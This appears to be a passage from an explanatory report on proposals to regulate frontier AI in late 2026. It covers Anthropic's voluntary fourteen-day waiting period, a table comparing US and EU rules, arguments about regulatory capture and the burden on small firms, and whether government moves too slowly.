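Anthropic has adopted a fourteen-day period for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei said the period might grow. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This voluntary delay supports Sacks's argument that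 companies can slow down without a law. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, and the company can end them at any time.

A legal waiting period would need careful drafting. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones that each fell below that threshold. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed the full waiting period would prevent this. Anthropic's own rule also lets a new model do safety and security work immediately. An evaluator would have to check that this work wasn't actually capabilities research, which would require access to the company's logs.

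| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Relies mainly on | Outside testing | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Companies and the auditors they hire | Promised, without terms | The company |
| June executive order | In force, but companies choose whether to take part | Companies' consent and government testers | Encouraged for 30 days before release | The company |
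| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies' disclosures, backed by state fines | Companies must say whether they used it | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Companies' disclosures and a state office | Companies must say whether they used it | The company |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | The state, with evaluators whom companies choose | Required by the code, with exemptions | The European Commission, within the EU |
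| Amodei's principles | A proposal | The state and licensed or embedded evaluators | Required | The government |

### Regulatory capture and smaller firms

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes the suspicion that the leading companies want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), the column that prompted this remark, VandeHei and Allen treat the companies' pleas for rules as a sincere admission that they don't trust themselves.

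Whatever the motive, oversight would burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose an embedded team of six costs $3 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% for a start-up that brings in $30 million. Testing fees, security rules and lawyers would add to the cost, and delay would hurt a company with one product more than a company with twenty.

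Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the largest developers. Amodei's principles cover companies at or near the frontier, and ARI's blueprint covers only a handful of well-funded ones. That answers the objection for most start-ups, which build on other companies' models. It doesn't help newcomers that want to train frontier models themselves, and those are the competitors the leaders have most reason to fear. Exempting newcomers with low revenue, as California partly does, is risky because a company can raise billions and train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. Public funding for the evaluators would work better, since it would cover part of the cost and keep the check in place.

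Licensing raises a stronger concern about regulatory capture than the proposed government power to halt training. That power would hit Anthropic harder than almost anyone, so commercial self-interest is a poor explanation for requesting it. But Anthropic is already paying Accenture to expand Accenture's capacity for evaluation work. If the licensing rules came to describe the methods Accenture's evaluators had learned at Anthropic, competitors would have to meet a standard that Anthropic had largely shaped. An agency could reduce this risk by setting the rules itself and publishing them for comment before approving any firm.

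In September, Sacks also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". Amodei's answer, which Stanton quotes, is that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, however safely the others operated. Anthropic's own conduct gives him some support, since it thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right but has chosen 14 days while its rivals have no wait at all. A sceptic could say that Anthropic doesn't believe in the danger enough to accept the longer wait. A law would make that question less important, because every frontier company would have to wait.

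### Whether government is too slow

Amodei agrees with much of the complaint about speed. In June he wrote that "AI is advancing at a lightning pace" while policy "moves very slowly", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). New York's law will take effect a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, whereas the accord should put auditors in six companies within about three months.

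The accord was quick partly because it left the difficult questions open. A law could also move faster if it fixed only the main duties and let an agency update the tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration sets technical rules for aircraft without going back to Congress each time. Amodei used the FAA as a model in his June essay. An agency overseeing AI would still need people who understand frontier models, and Trump has said that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The findings of the British and American institutes suggest that government can hire such people, although the American institute is short of money.

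Others would rely more on the courts. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants "robust legal liability" along with regulation, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. Liability needs no inspectors, and it gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But it takes effect after the harm, and no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. Amodei would keep existing liability alongside regulation, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing it had followed the rules. He would also leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

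Any federal law will probably have to wait for political change in Washington. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Newsweek that some Republicans may now be willing to work with them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University considers a bipartisan approach possible but unlikely, and he expects the administration to veto whatever Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.
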